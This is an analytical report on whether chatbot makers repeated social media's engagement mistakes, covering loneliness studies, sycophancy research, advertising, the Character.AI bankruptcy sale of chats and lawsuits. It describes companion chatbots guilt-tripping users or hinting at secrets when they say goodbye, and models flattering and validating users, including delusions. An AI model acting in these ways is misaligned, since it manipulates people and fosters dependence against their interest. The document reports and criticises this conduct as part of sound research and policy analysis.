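The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than people who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

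This doesn't prove that ChatGPT made anyone lonely. The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. Phang told Platformer, in *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, that these were correlations from a preliminary study. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the slight overall fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from the time of year. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Fang and colleagues reported better results for voice after adjusting for time spent, but voice also changed how long people talked, so that adjustment is hard to interpret.

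People in the trial used the text version for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the engaging voice for 6.2. The gap between text and voice may exist only because speaking takes longer than typing. But the two voices differed only in their instructions, and people used the engaging one about a tenth longer. The most common condition among the heaviest users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is also the closest to how people use a companion chatbot.

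Platformer gave OpenAI credit for publishing this research, and contrasted it with Meta, which had done far less work of this kind since the 2021 disclosures. The credit is deserved, because Facebook had studied harm and kept its findings private. But learning from Facebook also meant using such research to decide what to release. Five weeks after publishing, OpenAI released HH, and it later conceded that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its process for approving models.

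The largest gap in the MIT trial was that it had only a correlation. A later experiment provides evidence of cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became modestly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they had started again. They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers.

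The findings of Zhao and colleagues are awkward for companies because 84 percent of participants used AI mainly for productivity. Some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the chatbot. Removing flattery and romance from a chatbot would not stop people from turning to it instead of each other for this kind of help. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from early 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing, in the broad sense, with human interaction. The study suggests that chatbots do compete with human interaction, though the strategy paper was probably not meant as a plan to isolate customers.

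### Companions that resist goodbyes

A conversation, unlike an infinite feed, has a natural place to stop. It is the goodbye, and some companion chatbots argue with it.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played a user 200 times on each app, chatting for four exchanges and then saying it was time to leave. Two people judged whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative. In a manipulative reply, the chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at a secret, or write that it had grabbed the user's arm.

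Manipulative answers averaged 37.4 percent across five of the apps: 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit, and it sold no paid extras at the time.

To test whether such lines work, the researchers built their own companion and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for fifteen minutes. Each then said goodbye and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the weakest line, a plea that the chatbot existed solely for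 the user, more than doubled the time people stayed.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hinted secret, and anger explained many of the extra messages elsewhere. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

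The audit can't establish that anyone at these companies wrote the lines or asked for them. Users create many of the characters on apps such as Character.AI, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce pleading messages without being instructed to. But a company that measures success by time spent in the app would have little reason to remove the pleading, and the result at Flourish shows that a company can run a chatbot without it.

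Chai came lowest of the five, which is surprising because it had trained its chatbot for retention. One possible reason is that making users feel guilty may keep them in the app a few minutes longer but drive them away within a month. In the researchers' last experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it. If so, a company that measures return visits after thirty days has some commercial reason to avoid the crudest tricks, but this reasoning doesn't extend to flattery, which people like.

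### Why flattery brings people back

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the result of OpenAI's A/B test was not a one-off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The 11 included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the problem was not limited to one company or one week in April.

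In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel they had had with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Across the experiments, people were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic chatbot. They answered the questionnaire after only one conversation, and the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, which would put some people off. But the results match OpenAI employees' account that users came back to the version that validated them most.

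Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and used a neutral chatbot for comparison. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no such conversations. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with others, but they had become nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

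Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, although the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation. Commercial chatbots that remember their users may have a stronger effect. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

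Cheng and colleagues write that the lesson of social media for companies is to look beyond immediate satisfaction. They doubt that market forces will correct the problem, because the harmful feature also attracts users.

### Corrections, and the pressure to undo them

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. These changes address the mistake it made in releasing HH.

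In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier trial found the new model much better in simulated mental health crises. It still did poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots, which may be because it is hard to train a chatbot to help people whose problem is the chatbot itself. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found the same weakness in ChatGPT for Teens.

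The same month, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. This is the OpenAI measure most like an Instagram feature, and Platformer had proposed in March 2025 that chatbot makers borrow such nudges from social networks. OpenAI improved on Instagram's reminders, which users had to switch on, by making its own the default. But Character.AI already had hourly notices, so OpenAI could have copied a competitor instead. A reminder is also easy to add. It interrupts a long conversation but doesn't change the replies that made it long, and testers in 2026 hardly ever saw one.

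Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules on the subject. OpenAI's Model Spec, to which it later added its principles for teenagers, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH, but the rule failed because OpenAI had no test to enforce it. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 goes further. It instructs the model not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. That seems to reflect a lesson from social media. Because Anthropic uses the document in training, it has more effect than a statement of values on a website, though how much more is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models, among others, before this version of the rules, so an outsider would need to repeat the comparison to know whether the rules changed anything.

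OpenAI's corrections came under commercial pressure almost as soon as it released GPT-5. Some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. Roytburg (2025) reported that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, and that Altman admitted the company had botched the launch. OpenAI still kept the less validating GPT-5 as the default, but the safety improvement had lost it goodwill among the users most attached to the old model.

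OpenAI's October analysis of signs of psychosis and mania also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent of users. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now choose among personalities.

Turley then declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

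A company can meet a target for daily users without trying to make anyone dependent, for example by attracting new customers, fixing faults or answering faster. This target is troubling because it came with the explanation that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, so the most obvious way to meet it was to make the model warmer.

In December Altman followed with a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, Newsday reported. The Mainstream added that Altman had told teams to rely more on one-click feedback from ordinary users and less on professional reviewers. Schechner and colleagues also describe a memo in which Altman referred to such signals. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had traced HH's flattery partly to that kind of feedback. The company may have learned to use it safely. In the toy calculation a small weight on likes does no harm, and OpenAI now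 had tests for sycophancy that it had lacked in April. Outsiders can't check this without the weights or the test results.

OpenAI's later models suggest a compromise. Fortune (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 had guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o, but that OpenAI had also taken account of users who missed the older model's warmth. By then only 0.1 percent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still talked to GPT-4o daily. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also fell short of its hope of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It is impossible to say whether a warmer chatbot would have reached that number, but the company did not put growth above everything else.

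### Do return visits measure usefulness?

OpenAI responds to the charge that it designs for engagement by saying it pursues "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI watches return visits as a sign that people find the product "useful enough to come back to".

This argument has some merit. People do come back to a good dictionary, and a chatbot that nobody uses twice is probably not much help. Return visits are also a better measure than time spent, which would count a user who gets an answer in thirty seconds and comes back the next day as a failure. Chai's results support distinguishing the two measures, because the replies that lengthened conversations most were not the ones that improved retention most.

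But people also return for reasons other than usefulness, and the measure counts every return the same way. Imagine that 60 of every 100 users come back to a chatbot each day, 55 because it helps them and 5 because they have come to depend on it. Engineers then try a warmer version that gives slightly worse advice. Only 52 users now return for the help, but 11 return out of dependence, so the total rises 5 percent, to 63. Anyone looking only at the total would release the warmer version and believe that the product had become more useful.

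These numbers are invented, but each part of the example has happened in practice. HH brought people back more often and was worse for them. Cheng and colleagues found that people wanted to return to a chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. Some of the most useful things a chatbot can do, such as sending someone to a doctor or persuading them to ring their sister, will lower the figure.

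After HH, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would catch obvious flattery like the soggy cereal cafe joke, which people soon stop enjoying. It might miss subtler flattery, since the people Ibrahim and colleagues followed felt better understood by their sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed. If the product has changed what satisfies users, asking whether they are satisfied has the same weakness as counting their visits.

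A company could measure how its chatbot affects users' lives outside the chat. It could ask a random sample of consenting users to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, and compare how they fared with users who continued. It could also check, for each new version, whether extra visits come from people finishing more tasks or from the small group whose late-night conversations are full of pet names. OpenAI built software to recognise that group in 2024, but it has not published how the group's return visits changed when it released HH or when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

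## Did they avoid social media's business model?

ChatGPT carried no adverts for just over three years, which was the clearest difference between OpenAI's business and Meta's. OpenAI began testing adverts on American users on 9 February 2026. Anthropic has refused to carry adverts, while Meta uses what people tell its chatbot to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its users' conversations up for sale with the rest of its platform.

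### What subscribers and advertisers pay for

A subscriber pays the same fee however long they talk, and every reply costs the company computing power. An advertiser pays for each chance to be seen. So, roughly,

profit from a subscriber = monthly fee − cost per message × messages

profit from a user who sees adverts = (advert income per message − cost per message) × messages.

The table uses invented numbers: a fee of $20 a month, a cost of 1 cent per message and advert income of 1.5 cents per message.

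| Type of user | Profit at 300 messages a month | Profit at 900 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $17.00 | $11.00 |
| Free user, no adverts | −$3.00 | −$9.00 |
| Free user, with adverts | $1.50 | $4.50 |

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI was better off when people used its products less, which fits the first two rows. In the third row, each extra message earns the company money and may also reveal something that helps it target the next advert.

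A company that lives on subscriptions also wants its users to form a habit, because people who stop opening an app tend to stop paying for it. If 10 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays ten months and, at $20 a month, pays $200. Cutting cancellations to 5 percent doubles that to $400. But a subscription company has less reason than an advertising company to want each visit to be long.

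Companies can also use subscriptions to profit directly from users' attachment. Replika put erotic messages on its paid plan, and several of the companion apps that pressed users to stay when they said goodbye sold subscriptions. Charging users removes one reason to hold their attention, but a company still benefits when a lonely person pays $20 a month to keep a companion.

### OpenAI turns to advertising

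In 2023 Altman declined to rule out adverts. In May 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that he saw adverts as a last resort for OpenAI, and that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling". That December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was considering adverts, then added that it had no active plans for them. In June 2025 Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that he was not totally against adverts and liked the ones on Instagram. He also said that changing ChatGPT's answers for whoever paid most would destroy users' trust.

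OpenAI announced its test of adverts in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026. The test covered American adults on the free version and on Go, the cheapest subscription, so some paying subscribers would also see adverts. The company promised to label adverts clearly, put them below the answer, and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. It also said it would not sell conversations to advertisers or let advertisers read them. It would not show adverts to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics.

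These rules address some of the right problems. Labelling adverts and placing them below an independent answer, for example, deals with Sanders and Schneier's worry about disguised recommendations. But the promise about minors depends on age prediction, so a 15-year-old the software mistakes for an adult can see adverts. Advertisers can't read a conversation, but OpenAI's software can use the conversation's subject to choose the advert.

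Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, she wrote, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She warned that advertising based on what they had shared could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. She did not consider adverts immoral, and accepted that AI is expensive to run.

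Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned the votes. A vote was binding only if 30 percent of users took part. In the last one, in December 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users voted. Most of them opposed the changes, which included ending the votes, but Facebook went ahead. Hitzig also cited the Federal Trade Commission's finding that privacy changes Facebook presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

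She saw early signs of the same erosion at OpenAI. She said the company's principles ruled out optimising engagement *solely* to earn more from advertising, yet it was reportedly optimising for daily active users anyway. The word "solely" makes that rule very hard to break, since a warmer model always has some other purpose too. Her suggestion that OpenAI had probably raised daily use by making ChatGPT more flattering was an inference, but the history of the HH update makes it reasonable.

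Google's search adverts may be a closer match than Facebook's history. Google has labelled them for more than twenty years, so advertising doesn't always destroy the rules around it. But Google long ago dropped the coloured background that set adverts apart from ordinary results, which is the kind of small, gradual change Hitzig feared.

Altman had argued for adverts a few days before Hitzig's essay appeared, while answering a rival's television commercial. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports his argument that adverts bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. This is a serious point, and Hitzig granted most of it. The great majority of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and she noted that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month.

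She denied that companies had to choose between carrying adverts and excluding people who could not pay, and proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that funds free access, much as American telephone companies pay towards rural service. A company could carry adverts but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over which conversations it may use to target adverts. Or users could place their data in a cooperative, as members of MIDATA in Switzerland do with their health records. The board is the easiest for one company to adopt alone, and would have answered her objection most directly. A surcharge would drive business customers to competitors unless every company charged it.

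Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises. They could ask the same thousand shopping questions on free accounts and on ad-free paid ones, using the same model, and count how often the answers from each group name a current advertiser's products. A persistent gap would suggest that adverts were influencing the answers. It is much harder to tell whether advertising income affects which version of a model OpenAI releases, because paying users would get that version too.

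OpenAI introduced adverts when they became worth having, which a company that had accepted the lesson about attention would not have done. It can fairly reply that "last resort" was never a promise, and its rules are stricter than any Facebook began with. It seems to have learned to carry adverts more carefully than Facebook did, but not to have accepted that it should do without them.

### What Anthropic and Meta chose

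Anthropic announced on 4 February 2026 that Claude would stay free of adverts. It argued that advertising incentives tend to grow once a company has introduced them, citing the history of earlier ad-supported products. This is almost the same as Hitzig's argument. The announcement is one of the few public documents in which a chatbot maker gives the experience of older internet businesses as a reason for a decision.

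Anthropic then spent heavily to publicise the decision. Its commercials at that weekend's Super Bowl showed adverts interrupting private conversations with a chatbot, and ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman replied that OpenAI would never run adverts of the kind shown. Publicity is therefore a rival explanation for Anthropic's policy. The policy also cost little, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and, as Hitzig pointed out, has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

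Anthropic's policy against adverts could also change. The company said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. WhatsApp's founders had also been firmly against adverts, but Facebook bought the messaging service in 2014 and it began showing them in 2025.

Meta went furthest in applying social media's business model to its chatbot. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and adverts they saw on its other services. Someone who asked the chatbot about hiking might later see adverts for boots on Instagram. Users could opt out only by not using the chatbot. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics and sexual orientation to target adverts.

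This gives Meta a reason to want long, revealing conversations even if it shows no adverts beside them. The change did not apply at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, where privacy law is stricter. This suggests that Meta held back in those places because the law compelled it to.

### Chatbot companies build feeds

In 2025 several chatbot makers also began building feeds, the product that had made social media so hard to put down. In August Character.AI added a feed where users could scroll through scenes and videos made with its characters and join in. On 25 September Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its chatbot's app. OpenAI followed with Sora five days later.

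Sora is the best evidence that OpenAI understood the harms of social media feeds. Altman wrote at the launch that the company felt some trepidation, that social media had done harm as well as good, and that an app like Sora could become addictive. OpenAI's announcement listed doomscrolling, addiction and isolation among its main concerns. OpenAI cited social media as a reason for particular design choices on the day Sora came out, before the app had caused any scandal.

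The design matched the statements fairly well. Besides the parental controls, Sora limited by default how many videos teenagers could see in its feed each day. The feed favoured videos from people the user followed and videos likely to inspire the user to make something. Users could tell the ranking software in ordinary words what they wanted to see, and the app would periodically ask them how they were feeling. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. Altman promised that OpenAI would make major changes if most users did not feel after six months that Sora had made their lives better, and would close the app if those changes failed.

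OpenAI applied the lessons on moderation less thoroughly. Within about two weeks of the launch, users had made so many disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate complained, and OpenAI blocked his likeness.

Altman's promise was never really tested, because OpenAI announced in March 2026, just under six months after the launch, that it would close Sora. Press accounts attributed the closure to the cost of computing power and fading interest. It is unclear whether the limits would have survived if the app had succeeded, or if OpenAI had begun to sell adverts in it, as Instagram did after its first three years.

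### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" and said it would close the platform unless a buyer would keep it running. The platform still had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

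Few social networks keep people on for that long. Yet the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*), or about 70 cents for each monthly user. Lawsuits were part of the cost. Meta takes in almost $5 a month, nearly all of it from adverts, for each person who uses its apps daily. Character.AI had copied the way social media holds users' attention but had not found a comparable way to profit from it. Its users' writing was one of the valuable assets it had left.

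The company's records covered more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each conversation was linked to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

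Many users had reason to think their chats were private. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) recounts that testers for two consumer groups met a therapist character that promised to keep everything "just between you and me". A chatbot's invented promise may not bind its maker, but the company could have trained its characters not to make such promises. The company also told users in its written policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

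Character.AI based its defence on a different part of the same policy. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy on the filing date prohibits passing it to outsiders. The judge must then get advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, before approving a sale that departs from the policy. According to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that it needed no ombudsman because its policy allowed such a transfer. It also said it was too short of money for a long process.

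The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. However, anoni.net found that a version from August 2025 already let the company disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets, so the company's legal argument may be sound. That argument still depends on a distinction between selling data and selling a business that owns the data, and few 14-year-olds would have made that distinction.

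Congress created the ombudsman's role in 2005, largely because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that went bankrupt in 2000 and tried to sell its customers' details after promising never to share them. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The case predates Facebook, and anyone collecting children's confidences in 2022 could have known about it.

Disney bid this time too, offering $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, without any user data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid of $10 million for the platform and the conversations. It had been registered on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose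 its investment strategy. Character.AI later had to reveal that the money came from Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The two sides signed a contract on 16 November, and *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes its terms. Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the conversations move without anyone's further consent and free the buyer from liability for what users and characters had already said to each other. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists 18 November as the deadline for objecting to the sale, which left two days to read the contract.

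The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and resell the conversations without telling anyone, and that bankruptcy did not free the company from privacy laws such as COPPA. They asked the judge to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. A policy analyst had told Smalley in October that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy, but the contract signed two weeks later was plainly meant to prevent that. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

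The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, which Giella credits to pressure from the states (*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The ombudsman and the Trustee dropped their objections to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder once they knew who was behind it, but this did not mean they approved the sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, beating a competing bid of $22.5 million in cash. It will pay more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won its licence. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denied that this was a sale of user data to a data buyer, saying that the new owner would keep the platform running and existing users would keep their chats. It also said that no under-18 user's account or data would be transferred. The judge still had to approve both deals,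 at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

The cash price more than doubled even though minors were excluded, so the exclusion evidently did not ruin the sale. Competition between bidders probably explains the increase, but Character.AI could still have offered the exclusion in October instead of waiting for 42 attorneys general to demand it.

The exclusion may also miss some chats that people had as minors. A girl who confided in a character at 15, in 2023, is now 18, and her account may no longer count as a minor's. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which would include hers. The exclusion could also miss teenagers who registered as adults, unless the company has identified them as minors.

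Character.AI's models are also part of the sale, and the company has acknowledged training them on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models before, including in 2022, after the diet company WW collected children's data through its Kurbo app. A similar order here could leave the buyer with little to run, so the judge would have to weigh the platform's survival against how the company built it.

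Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 but still held their conversations a year later. It had some reason to keep them, because families were suing and it couldn't destroy evidence. But that would justify keeping particular records with restricted access, not listing 2.1 million children's accounts among the assets available to a buyer.

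## Did courts and legislatures act sooner than they did on social media?

Lawyers, state attorneys general and state legislatures all acted sooner on chatbots than they had on social media. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI 21 months after ChatGPT reached 100 million users. Instagram had been that large for almost nine years before a parent brought the first prominent suit blaming its design for a child's death. Congress has not acted sooner, and had passed no law on chatbots by August 2026.

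### Suing over the design

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The law ended many suits against platforms before anyone had examined the evidence. In 2006 a 14-year-old girl and her mother sued MySpace, then the leading social network, after a man she had met there assaulted her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that their complaint was really about MySpace's failure to screen its users' messages, so Section 230 blocked the suit.

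Lawyers eventually got around this with design-defect claims, in which plaintiffs argue that a product's design, and not only the content it carried, caused harm. Courts had developed such claims for products like cars and power tools, and judges generally apply one of two tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test often depends on whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost.

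The breakthrough came in 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men had died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour, and one of them had been using a Snapchat filter that showed his speed on a photo. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. An appeals court let them sue because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling hundreds of suits against Meta and other platforms, let families sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 protected endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, which probably did most to hold children's attention. A California state judge had taken a broader view the month before and allowed negligence claims over the platforms' design. Those claims led to the Los Angeles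 verdict of March 2026.

Chatbot makers are easier to sue this way than social media companies. Someone suing Instagram has to separate the harm done by its feed from the harm done by users' posts, whereas a model that OpenAI trained writes all of ChatGPT's replies. Section 230 protects companies from liability only for content that another person or company provides, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot's own words. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

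No court seems to have settled whether Section 230 protects chatbots, however. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the best-known ruling, in Garcia's case, concerned other defences. Section 230 could still apply where a chatbot quotes a website, or where one user writes a character for others to talk to.

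### The ruling on Character.AI

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The defendants had argued mainly that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that Character.AI was not a product.

Character.AI based its free speech defence on its users' right to receive the characters' messages. Conway agreed that the company could raise that right for them. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of its young male customers.

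But the company also had to show that the characters' words were speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage". Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games and its chats to exchanges on social media, both of which have constitutional protection. Conway replied that the company had to explain *how* they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Character.AI had not explained why words that a language model strings together also communicate ideas.

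The ruling doesn't establish that a chatbot's output is unprotected. Law professor Eric Goldman draws attention to the qualifier "at this stage" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The free speech group FIRE calls Conway's treatment of the First Amendment cursory and says that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). It also points out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

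Conway's answer to the second defence may matter more. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from the "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Lawyers suing a chatbot maker therefore still have to separate design from content, as they did with platforms, but now because of the First Amendment instead of Section 230.

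Some features are clearly matters of design. Garcia alleged that characters stuttered, showed three dots as though typing, and insisted they were real people. A character's opinion about death would be an idea, but its plea to "come home" is harder to classify, because it is an expression that the company's training nonetheless made likely.

Conway also let Garcia's claims against Google continue. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied it with tailored computing services, while knowing from its own research that such models could be dangerous. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter in 2023, but Twitter had given terrorists only the service it gave everybody. If other judges accept this distinction, a cloud company that works closely with a chatbot maker could share liability.

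All of this was preliminary, since Conway had to accept Garcia's allegations as true and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. The settlement in January 2026 ended the case before anyone had to prove what caused Sewell Setzer's death. Causation may be the hardest thing to prove in any later trial. OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT.

### The states sue OpenAI

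Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, according to *AI Chatbots*, a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June.

Florida's suit has ten counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give dangerous advice. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also includes a design-defect claim that relies on both traditional tests. Florida argues that ordinary consumers don't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions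 about self-harm, and that the dangers outweigh the benefits.

Florida's allegations about engagement are much like those in lawsuits against Instagram. The state alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations by suggesting where to take them next, mimics emotion to win trust, and draws people further in with its memory, which is on by default. The alleged motive differs slightly from Meta's. Florida says long conversations give OpenAI training data and push people towards more expensive subscriptions. It also claims that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI collects their data without a parent's consent.

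In one passage, Florida goes further than the evidence by describing sycophancy as a "feature" designed to manipulate users. The published accounts of the HH update suggest that OpenAI put too much weight on what users liked, not that it set out to deceive them. Florida also claims negligence, which would fit those accounts better.

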